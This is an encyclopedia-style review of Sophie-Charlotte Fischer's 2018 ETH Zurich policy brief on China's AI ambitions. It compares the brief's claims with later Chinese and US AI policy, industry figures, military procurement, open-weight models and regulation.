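# "Artificial Intelligence: China's High-Tech Ambitions", the 2018 ETH Zurich policy brief

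## The brief and its argument

*Artificial Intelligence: China's High-Tech Ambitions* is a four-page policy brief by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer on China's national effort in artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for Security Studies (CSS), a security policy centre at ETH Zurich, published it in February 2018. Seven months earlier, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the AI Plan), with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Fischer set out to judge how seriously to take the plan and what it meant for the United States, then the leader in AI.

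The brief is number 220 in the series *CSS Analyses in Security Policy*. CSS publishes two a month, each in German, French and English. The topics of the issues just before Fischer's included Italian and Polish defence policy, the oil cartel OPEC and the peace in Mali, so the series was for people who follow security policy in general rather than AI specialists.

Fischer was then a doctoral student at CSS. Her dissertation covered the private sector's role in developing dual-use (civilian and military) technologies, ways of regulating military AI, and the AI strategies of China and the United States. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, adds in an undated profile that she had worked with the UN's disarmament office and the NATO Defense College, and that she was a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. ETH Zurich's list of her publications includes a 2022 paper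 on the technological "decoupling" of China and the United States. She also wrote a 2023 chapter on export controls, government rules that ban or license the sale of listed goods abroad.

### The setting: imitation, innovation and a game of Go

The brief opens by describing how China grew from a closed agricultural society into the world's second-largest economy after Deng Xiaoping began to open the country in 1978. In Fischer's account, this growth relied mainly on cheap labour and on technology acquired or copied from abroad. China's leaders now wanted growth to come from invention. She cites Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial policy meant to end the association of "Made in China" with cheap mass-produced goods, and the 13th Five-Year Plan, for 2016 to 2020.

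AI was only a small part of this drive at first. According to *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Five-Year Plan listed AI among six critical areas for emerging industries, and officials presented it as one useful technology among many until the AI Plan of 2017.

As evidence that China's move to innovation was real, Fischer notes that its research spending was second only to that of the United States and that one in three "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, was Chinese. Neither figure measures invention directly, since the first is spending and the second depends on investors' valuations. Her more specific evidence is that China was already strong in telecommunications and e-commerce but still behind in semiconductors. She concludes that China could innovate, and that the remaining question was how innovative it would be in future technologies.

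In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go, years before experts had thought a program could master the game. According to Fischer, the defeat was a major wake-up call for China's leaders and led them to make AI a national priority.

The evidence for this story is thinner than its popularity suggests. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* repeats it, as does an article from The Verge that calls it China's "Sputnik moment". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduced the Verge article on its website (CNAS 2017). Both articles rely on the same *New York Times* interviews with two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government. There is also some doubt about which match mattered. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* ties the AI Plan to the Chinese champion Ke Jie's loss to AlphaGo in May 2017, less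 than two months before the plan. That seems very little time to draft a plan that reaches into nearly every part of the economy, so Fischer's earlier date is more plausible.

Even so, some of the policy predated both matches. The Five-Year Plan came out in the same month as the Lee Sedol match, so its drafters can hardly have been reacting to it. In May 2016 China's planning ministry issued a three-year AI roadmap, which the French Treasury (DG Trésor) describes as an extension of an existing plan for the internet economy. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The Go matches probably made AI a higher priority for the leadership, but they did not start the effort.

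Fischer also quotes the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as saying that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Guillaume and Pajot (2018), in *La guerre de l'intelligence artificielle aura-t-elle lieu ?*, date the remark to September 2017 and give more of it, including a milder sentence in which Putin called AI the future of all humanity. The remark is a sign of how leaders had begun to talk about AI, but it is not evidence about China, and none of Fischer's premises depends on it.

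### What the brief means by AI

In a separate box, Fischer defines AI as a system's ability to do tasks that would ordinarily take human intelligence, and adds that no definition is generally accepted. Most of what she discusses relies on machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in examples and applies them to new data, without programmers writing out the rules or defining the patterns beforehand. Training the algorithm takes a great deal of data and powerful chips. Fischer considers data a Chinese strength and chips a weakness.

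She then distinguishes narrow AI, which can do one task such as translation, from general AI, which would have all the cognitive powers of the human mind. She writes that every existing system was narrow "without exception". That was a fair description in early 2018, when AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go but do nothing else.

Neither category, though, fits current models, which handle many kinds of task but match people at only some of them. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini models reason across several kinds of input, partly using techniques from AlphaGo, and still treats general AI as something to be built.

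The brief does not discuss general AI any further. When Fischer describes China as a possible "AI superpower", she means a country that uses many narrow systems widely, in factories, courts, policing and the armed forces, rather than the first country to build a machine with human-level abilities.

### The argument in three premises

Fischer does not number her steps, but the argument comes apart into three premises and a conclusion.

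1. **China's leadership is committed and has a strategy.** The AI Plan has three steps: catch up by 2020, overtake by 2025, lead the world by 2030. Fischer finds it vague about means and reads it mostly as a signal that the top of the Communist Party puts AI first. She argues that it is "no paper tiger" because ministries began to carry it out within half a year, above all through an action plan for 2018 to 2020 from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
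2. **China has favourable conditions, along with real weaknesses.** It has close ties between state and companies, a great deal of data, light regulation, and free access to research that others publish. It is short of advanced AI chips and of experienced researchers.
3. **The United States leads, but its lead is shrinking and it has no strategy.** American companies built the lead. The government, in Fischer's view, was neglecting science and had concentrated on blocking Chinese investment.

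She concludes that China's ambitions are likely to set off a technology race, in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get to a decisive technology first. In the long run, the balance of power in key technologies could tilt further towards China.

The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. One weak point is the step from China's plan to China's progress. CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), published the same month as the brief, argues that private companies' efforts came before the government's support. If the companies would have advanced anyway, their success is weak evidence that the plan works. Fischer partly grants this when she describes the plan as a way to accelerate an industrial development already under way. The strength of her first premise then depends on how much the state can speed up that development, which nobody could measure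 in February 2018.

The other is the step from a missing American strategy to a lost American lead. Fischer credits the lead largely to Google, Amazon and Facebook, and says that such companies were steering AI in the United States because the government was not. If they got ahead without a national strategy, it is not obvious why they would need one to stay ahead. Near the end of the brief, she answers that the companies depend on things that government controls, especially the admission of foreign researchers and support for science and education, and she saw Washington cutting back on both. This argument is stronger than the one about strategy and separate from it, since a government could publish an AI strategy and still turn researchers away.

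Fischer writes that if China becomes an AI superpower, the consequences for other countries will be significant, but that it remains to be seen whether China will act cooperatively or confrontationally. The brief therefore forecasts capability and rivalry without predicting what China would do with a lead.

### Evidence in four pages

The brief has no footnotes or bibliography. In the text, Fischer attributes the claim that the US leads in funding, companies and patents to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and the phrase "digital Leninism" to the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. Most of the other figures and judgements are unsourced.

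How much this matters depends on the claim. Anyone can check her account of the AI Plan's goals against the plan itself, which has been available in English since DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Her statements about what China's leaders perceived, or what woke them up, may well be right, but readers have to take them on trust.

Other work from the period was longer. Kania (2017) describes *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on China's military use of AI, as drawing on an extensive review of Chinese-language sources, and the report includes a list of references. A study of well over twenty pages from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford includes separate assessments of China's capacity in hardware, data, algorithms and the commercial sector. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) draws on four trips to China in 2018 and on meetings with senior officials and company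 executives. Officials choose what to tell a foreign visitor, which weakens interviews of this kind as evidence, but they at least show directly how officials and executives talked.

The brief offers a judgement of China's AI ambitions as of 2018, specific enough to check later. The judgement is also fairly restrained. Fischer discusses China's weaknesses as well as its strengths, while CNAS complained in the same month that commentators often hyped and sensationalised China's rise in AI.

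### The German and English versions

The German text, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), is in ETH Zurich's research repository. A blog has also reposted the English text, and the comparison below assumes that copy is accurate. The two versions share a structure and most of their sentences, but neither is a direct translation of the other.

| Subject | German version | English version |
| --- | --- | --- |
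| Technology race | By one assessment, it already exists | China's ambitions are likely to set one off |
| White House science office | Down to a quarter of its staff | Down to a third of its staff |
| Goal for 2020 | Catch up with the United States | Catch up with the West |
| Military prospects | China could gain a lead in military technology | China could keep the US from an "uncontested edge" in AI |
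| Technical standards | Passage on "China Standard 2035" | No mention |
| Research papers | No comparison | China ahead in number, behind in citations |
| Closing warning | China might benefit from the lack of an American strategy | The same, and the balance of power could tilt further towards China |

The most important difference between the German and English versions concerns the race. In the German summary, Fischer writes that China's ambitions lead to the assessment that a new race already exists, without saying whose assessment it is. In the English summary, the race is still to come. In both versions, the word "race" appears only in the summary and in one section heading, which ends with a question mark. The body of the brief describes Chinese ambition and American drift but does not show two governments speeding up in response to each other, so the more cautious English wording fits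 the text better.

The two figures for the Office of Science and Technology Policy cannot both be right for the same date, and neither version gives a head count that would show which is correct. Her point holds either way, since both describe a drastic cut.

The military passages differ in substance. The German version claims a Chinese lead over the United States in military technology, while the English version claims only that the United States has no uncontested lead. The German version offers no more evidence for its much stronger claim. The English version adds that the Chinese armed forces were already funding several AI research projects.

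Only the German version of the brief discusses standards. Fischer writes that news emerged in January 2018 of guidelines being prepared for a strategy called "China Standard 2035", which would include fields relevant to AI. She presumes that China wants to shape the infrastructure of the global industry by setting standards early, which would give its companies a lasting advantage. She also cites a saying from Chinese technology circles that third-rate companies make products, second-rate ones develop technologies and first-rate ones set the standards.

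Only the English version compares research papers. Fischer reports that China had already overtaken the United States in the number of AI publications, but that Chinese papers still had less impact by citations. This is some of the best evidence in either version for her claim that the American lead was real but shrinking, because it separates the quantity of research from its influence. The English version also has a firmer ending. The German version closes by saying that China might benefit from the lack of an American strategy, while the English goes on to warn that a less open American innovation system, and neglect of research and education, could shift the balance of power.

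## National strategies: what China planned and what the United States lacked

Fischer's first premise is that China had an AI strategy, and part of her third is that the United States did not. Both depend on what counts as a strategy. A government can use a plan to signal that AI is now a priority, to set targets, or to commit money and make particular offices responsible for the work. Fischer finds a signal and targets in the AI Plan, but her evidence of money and organisation comes from what ministries did in the following six months.

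### The AI Plan's wording

Fischer's summary of the three steps is neater than the text, and in one place stronger.

| Year | AI Plan, in DigiChina's translation | Fischer's summary | Target for core AI industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Catch up with the West | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | A "world-leading level" in "some technologies and applications" | Overtake the West | Over 400 billion yuan |
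| 2030 | World-leading levels overall; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The difference matters most for 2025, because a country can lead in some technologies and still be behind overall. The plan's drafters believed that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition in 2017, so on a literal reading it had met part of the 2025 goal eight years early. Officials who later ran the research programme under the plan issued a 2020 call for project proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, which refers to a two-step strategy of keeping pace and then leading, with no overtaking step either. Asking whether China had overtaken the United States by 2025 therefore tests Fischer's paraphrase rather than the Chinese goal.

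Most of the other goals are so vague that they would be hard to fail. "Important progress" in swarm intelligence by 2020, for example, could mean almost anything. The main exceptions are the targets for industry size, including one of 10 trillion yuan by 2030 for a wider group of "related industries".

### From plan to programme

Fischer lists four developments to show that the plan was "no paper tiger". In October 2017 the science ministry invited bids for 13 "transformative" technology projects, due by 2021, including an AI chip more powerful than one of Nvidia's. A month later Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek became the first members of an "AI National Team", meant to speed up work in priority areas such as self-driving cars. The industry ministry issued its action plan in December. In January 2018 the state news agency Xinhua reported that Beijing was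 building an AI campus for up to 400 companies.

In February 2018 these projects had only been announced. The ministries' quick reaction is good evidence that AI was a priority, but it was too early to know whether any of the projects worked. The companies in the National Team were already successful, so their later achievements are weak evidence that the plan was effective.

The action plan is the most informative of the four. It has four tasks: develop smart products in eight categories, strengthen the underlying hardware and software, bring AI into manufacturing, and build shared resources such as training data and test standards. Fischer mentions that it contains concrete targets but does not give any. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) has many for 2020, among them:

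- face recognition that detects more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes and identifies more than 90% correctly
- Chinese speech recognition with 96% average accuracy, and over 92% from five metres away
- translation between Chinese and English with over 85% accuracy
- camera mounts on consumer drones that are precise to 0.005 degrees
- smart TVs with more than 90% of the market.

These targets are much more specific than anything in the AI Plan, but many are still hard to check. A speech system's accuracy depends heavily on the recordings used to test it, and the ministry did not specify a test set for the speech target. The medical imaging target seems contradictory. It requires detection of more than 95% of common diseases, which would allow up to 5% of cases to be missed, but also a false negative rate below 1%. Perhaps the 95% refers to the range of diseases covered.

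The AI Plan did lead to funding and responsible offices, including an implementation office in the science ministry. A 2018 work plan set goals for 2020 in 16 areas and included forms for companies to apply for state support. It is available in English as *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 2020 call for proposals set criteria for each project, and one project had to produce a brain-inspired network of at least a million artificial neurons. So Fischer was right that the AI Plan would not remain only a document, even though the ministries supplied the details.

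### Did a Chinese chip meet the 2020 target?

The action plan's target for data-centre chips is easier to check because it uses standard units. The chip had to reach 128 TFLOPS, or 128 trillion calculations a second, using the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and deliver more than 1 TFLOPS per watt. A chip running at exactly 128 TFLOPS would therefore have to use less than 128 watts.

Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in August 2019, with a published performance of 256 TFLOPS and a maximum power draw of 310 watts, or about 0.83 TFLOPS per watt. The chip had twice the required speed but fell about 17% short of the efficiency target.

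This was still a strong result. Nvidia's V100, the leading American chip when the ministry wrote the action plan, offered 125 TFLOPS at 300 watts, or about 0.42 TFLOPS per watt. The ministry had apparently asked for slightly more speed than the V100 at over twice the efficiency, and Huawei got most of the way to that target in under two years. These are the companies' peak figures, and real training runs are slower. TSMC made the Ascend 910 in Taiwan, so the chip showed that China could design advanced AI hardware but not that it could manufacture it.

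### The industry targets

By official figures, China's core AI industry passed its 2030 target five years early. Industry minister Li Lecheng put the industry's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target.

The earlier figures make this less impressive. At the end of 2019 the core industry was worth only 51 billion yuan, according to a vice minister cited in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). It would have had to almost triple in a year to meet the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan. Xinhua (2021) gives 303.1 billion yuan for 2020, but this figure, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, covers the whole AI industry. Given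 the reported growth of 15.1%, it implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the ministry's core figure, so the two series clearly measure different things. Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020) notes that most forecasts for 2020 were far below the target. The target was probably missed, but these figures are not conclusive.

In June 2022, the minister at the time said that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That would meet the 2025 target three years early and mean growth of almost 130% a year since the end of 2019. Over the same period, the reported number of companies rose only from 2,600 to 3,000, so the average company would have become nearly seven times as large. I find a broader definition of "core" more plausible than growth on that scale.

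The ministry's company counts are also inconsistent. In September 2025 it said the number had grown from just over 1,400 to more than 5,000 in five years, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 5,000 AI companies* (2025), but in September 2020 it had counted more than 2,600.

Official estimates of the AI industry's size in 2024 also differ. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) puts the core industry at over 900 billion yuan. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025) reports an estimate of over 700 billion for the AI industry from the agency that publishes China's internet statistics. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) also implies about 700 billion, since it gives the city nearly 350 billion and describes this as half the national total. If 700 billion is right, and the industry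 grew in 2025 by the 40% that CAICT reports, it reached about 980 billion yuan that year, just short of the 2030 target. All these estimates are far above the 400 billion planned for 2025.

The total is also a poor measure of who has the best AI. According to China Daily (2026), applications made up 55% of the industry in 2025 and infrastructure 38%. Models and the software frameworks for building them made up only 7%, or roughly 84 billion yuan. CAICT has led the drafting of standards that define the AI sector and AI companies, nine years after the State Council set targets for the core and related industries.

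Even a perfect measure of China's success in AI would not show that the AI Plan caused it. China's technology companies were investing heavily before 2017, and demand for AI rose around the world after chatbots became popular in late 2022. Models and frameworks grew by 189% in 2025, much faster than the rest of the industry. The AI Plan mentions natural language understanding, but alongside swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and many other directions, so it is hard to credit its drafters with foreseeing this growth. Comparing similar companies or provinces that did and did not receive support would provide better evidence of the plan's effect.

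### Zeng's objection: a slogan that everyone could use

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist, argues that with the AI Plan, Beijing turned the existing efforts of provinces, ministries and companies into a national slogan rather than setting a coherent strategy from the top. In his account, they were competing for money and status, mostly with little thought for geopolitics.

The timing supports him, since 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans by the end of 2016. Many later plans continued the old ones under a new label, which helped provinces win central support. In Beijing, four central agencies were fighting for control of AI policy, and on one interpretation, the science ministry used the AI Plan to gain ground on the others.

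Zeng's best evidence is that the targets eleven provinces set for their core AI industries in 2020 add up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national target by reaching their own. Provinces trying to outdo each other could easily have set targets this high, but nobody dividing up a national plan would have.

Competition also led to waste. According to a Deloitte report that Zeng cites, "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, and some were set up to collect subsidies. These figures are hard to take literally, but they suggest that the "AI company" label meant very little.

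The best reply is that Beijing can steer the provinces by choosing what to reward, even without their obedience. Provinces relabelled their plans because the central government had something they wanted. All 14 of the early provinces issued further AI plans after July 2017. On this view, the national policy works through local rivalry, though it also causes duplication. The US government publication *China’s Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* also describes a more organised system than Zeng does, in which a vice premier oversees the plans and party guidance reaches universities and private companies.

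The reply supports the claim that China was committed to AI, but not that its strategy was coherent. Fischer's description of the AI Plan as an "all-of-nation strategy" suggests more coordination than there was. Her main reading still holds, because a plan that mostly signals that AI is a priority is close to what Zeng calls a slogan. Fischer and Zeng differ more on the plan's implications, since Zeng's account gives foreign governments less reason to judge China's future strength by it.

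### AI Plus

China's current policy puts more weight on the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The targets are now mainly for adoption. New AI devices and agents are to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

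Ministries again followed within half a year. Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026) describes a plan for manufacturing that eight government departments issued in January 2026. By 2027, the departments want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 model uses of AI in factories. China also has a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, which is modest compared with an industry of 1.2 trillion yuan.

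Targets of this kind are weak because a ministry can count 1,000 agents without knowing whether they are useful. The early adoption figures are not very informative either. Li said that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025. In December 2026, another ministry official quoted in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) still gave the same figure.

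### Did the United States lack a strategy?

Fischer's main evidence about the United States is what happened to the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the Obama administration published in October 2016. In the English version of the brief, she writes that the Trump administration immediately shelved it. The German version uses the milder "archiviert" (archived). The White House archives the outgoing president's web pages at every handover, so archiving alone does not show that anyone abandoned the plan.

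Later events suggest that the United States had not abandoned the 2016 plan, at least not for good. In June 2019 the Trump administration published an update that kept all seven research priorities and added an eighth, on partnerships with companies. The Biden administration added a ninth, on international cooperation, in 2023. Fischer's claim that the 2016 plan resembled China's is only partly true, because the American plan guided federal research spending but set no targets for the size of the industry and no date for leading the world.

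Her claims about the Office of Science and Technology Policy were better supported. Press counts from 2017 and early 2018 range from about 35 to 45 staff, compared with roughly 135 under Obama. The lower count is about a quarter of the Obama-era staff, the fraction in her German text, and the higher count is a third, the fraction in her English text, so both may have been correct at different times. The office had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019.

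The broader claim that the United States had no comprehensive vision for AI was fair in February 2018 but soon went out of date. A year later, Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative. It directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research but provided no new money, so it was mostly a signal, as Fischer considers China's AI Plan to be. Congress then created a permanent structure through the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021 and set up a coordinating office in the White House. In 2022, Congress provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. By then, the United States had a strategy by the standard Fischer applies to China.

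US federal AI strategy has not been stable. Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, his administration published America's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In November 2025, Trump added the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers into an AI platform for research. Companies still do most of the development, as they did in 2018, but federal policy can now change direction with each president, while China's 2017 plan runs to 2030.

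## China's advantages and weaknesses

Fischer's second premise is that ties to the state, open research, data and light regulation helped China develop AI, despite its shortage of chips and experienced researchers. She does not say how much each factor matters, so readers cannot tell from her list how close China was to the United States.

### Two other assessments from early 2018

Two analyses from the following weeks help fill this gap. In the first, the New America essay, the Chinese technology policy analysts Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich were more sceptical than Fischer about the state's role. They wrote that the four companies in the AI National Team had already started the projects the government assigned to them, and that officials seemed "keen to take credit for them".

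In March, Jeffrey Ding (2018) quantified the comparison in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. He divided AI development into four drivers, estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver, and averaged the four shares with equal weights. A score of 100 would therefore mean that one country had all of the world's AI capability.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
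| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Fischer describes China as following closely behind the United States, but China had about half the American capability on Ding's index. The two also disagree about data protection and ethics, where Ding saw an active debate in China and Fischer saw mostly an absence of constraints. The analyses by Fischer, Ding and Goodrich are not fully independent, since Ding thanks the other two for their comments.

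Ding acknowledges that the index is rough. Phone users are a poor measure of data, and the equal weights are arbitrary. But the American lead does not depend much on the weights. Ding calculates that data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. His own scores imply a higher figure. If data has weight *w* and the other drivers each have weight 1, China's total is 20*w* + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5*w* + 124.6, which are equal when *w* is about 5.2.

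China has since lost its lead on one of Ding's commercial measures. In 2017, Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, and American ones received 38%. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index. The 2025 figures leave out much of the Chinese state's investment, so the true gap is probably smaller.

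### Military-civil fusion and the Pentagon

Fischer calls the ties between government and companies "a crucial factor". Her main example is military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian bodies and the armed forces. In theory, this gives the armed forces access to the best civilian AI, and joint work on dual-use technology also helps the economy.

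The Pentagon had made AI central to its 2014 Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to preserve the American military's technological edge. Fischer thought that a risk-averse culture, slow procurement and a lack of appeal to AI experts were holding the Pentagon back. She considered a Chinese-style link between private and state resources "inconceivable" in the United States. As a model for an American alternative, she pointed to the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office that Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had created to bring commercial technology into the military.

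State-owned conglomerates had long dominated the contracts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and a policy of fusion does not guarantee that the PLA will buy from private companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three quarters reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies still won the most valuable contracts, and eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

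Some of the companies without reported state ownership are still close to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the National Team's iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners afterwards. Another, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a combat drone, one of the first complete weapons systems known to have come from outside the state-owned sector. Tengden's founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company.

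The PLA has access to a wide range of civilian suppliers, although McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy was responsible. There is much less evidence that fusion helps China develop AI. The 2,090 awards with a published value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is tiny compared with China's AI industry, but it excludes classified contracts, which may be much larger.

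The PLA's requests also look more like experiments than a large programme. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The requests were surprisingly open about sensitive needs, probably to reach commercial companies. They show what the PLA wanted rather than what it received.

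The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists several links between the AI company DeepSeek and the party-state. One is an affiliate's status as a national "high-tech enterprise", which is weak evidence of close ties because several hundred thousand Chinese companies have that status.

The Pentagon has widely copied DIUx's methods. Owen West, the current director of the office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, told DefenseScoop (2026) that it had "very little budget" at first. According to West (2026), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, the office pioneered a fast way of contracting with commercial companies in 2016, and the Pentagon made this the default for buying software in November 2025. As director, West has an interest in presenting the office as a success.

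Others still see the problems Fischer described. The Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) called for much faster entry for new suppliers. The Decoder reports that the researchers behind the PLA studies think slow procurement and conflicts with AI companies such as Anthropic are weakening the American position. I think Fischer's diagnosis of the Pentagon has proved more accurate than her contrast with China, where private companies also face barriers and mostly win small contracts.

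### Open research

China's second advantage, according to Fischer, is that AI researchers publish much of their work, unlike researchers in sensitive fields such as nuclear technology. China could therefore build on progress made anywhere. Fischer was right, and MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, also concludes that the country benefited greatly from global research networks.

But American companies could read the same papers. Open publication mainly helps those who are behind catch up rather than overtake. This fits Ding's view that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms but were weaker in fundamental research.

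The situation has since partly reversed. The top American laboratories now keep private the weights of their best models and much of how they trained them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes as the largest open model in the world.

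Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year from Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Guangming Online is state media, but the figure comes from Hugging Face. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one developer can download a model many times and a company can serve millions of people from a single copy.

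Moonshot had a practical reason to make its model's weights public. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so a shortage of chips limits its spread much less.

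Open weights reveal less than open research because they do not include the training data or the full training method. Even so, American developers can now study and build on leading Chinese models, while Chinese developers cannot do the same with the best American ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Openness still matters to China's position, but now largely as a way to win users abroad.

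### User data

China had more internet and smartphone users than any other country, and Fischer thought weak data protection gave its companies "tremendous volumes" of data for training. This view was common at the time. According to Ding, Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, considered data the most important driver of AI development.

Data is only useful for particular tasks. A billion mobile payment records can help a company detect fraud, but not diagnose cancer or translate English. Many tasks also need labels, such as a doctor's diagnosis for each scan, and these are often harder to get than the raw data. Data collected in China may not represent customers elsewhere. Ding adds that China's restrictions on moving data across borders protect its companies at home but make it harder to pool data with others.

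Extra data also has diminishing returns. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that each doubling of a language model's training data reduces its prediction error by only about 6%, provided that nothing else limits the model. On that basis, four times as many users would be a real advantage but not a decisive one, even if all their data were relevant.

China's large number of smartphone users gives it little advantage in collecting most of the data used to train language models. Developers first train these models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where there is far more English than Chinese. Chinese and American developers can both collect this text. User data becomes more useful later, when companies improve a model using people's conversations and ratings. But American chatbots have users all over the world, so China's large population does not guarantee its companies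 more feedback.

Fischer's argument works better for facial recognition, the technology she discusses most. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese facial recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them access to more surveillance data. This is good evidence for the data argument and for the value of state ties, because the useful data came from the government. It has little bearing on chatbots, which became the centre of the industry after 2022.

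### Regulation and "digital Leninism"

Fischer argues that weak regulation and "limited concern for ethical considerations" let China introduce new technology quickly, making its society "a gigantic test bed". She does not mention that the AI Plan itself called for initial AI laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess AI's safety by 2025, with a more complete system by 2030.

There were signs of change even before the brief came out. In January 2018, the government released a standard on personal information that one analyst considered more demanding than the EU's data protection rules, as Ding reports. It was only a recommended standard, so companies had no direct legal duty to follow it. Binding rules came later:

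- The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021.
- Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022, and rules on deepfakes in January 2023.
- Since August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and have had to register their algorithms. Their output must also reflect "core socialist values".
- Since June 2025, companies generally cannot make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work.
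- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

China therefore met the vague 2025 goal in substance, although it had no comprehensive AI law by the end of that year. For chatbots, the contrast between China and the United States is now almost the opposite of the one Fischer drew. According to American Affairs, China actively regulates algorithms, while the United States hesitates to regulate them or the models built on them.

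These rules may not have slowed Chinese AI development much. The generative AI rules do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, and the facial recognition rules exempt research and algorithm training. Chinese developers face more obstacles when releasing a product than when building one. Fischer's claim about how quickly China could introduce AI no longer generally holds for products aimed at the public.

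By early 2018, the Chinese state was already using facial recognition in millions of surveillance cameras. Fischer acknowledges that this can help the police solve crimes, but warns of closer surveillance and less privacy. She uses Heilmann's term "digital Leninism" for the government's strategy of using AI and big data to control society and coordinate the economy. Heilmann worried that the model would spread to other countries. Ding had a similar concern about "robust authoritarianism", but thought China could also contribute to ethical norms, according to Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018).

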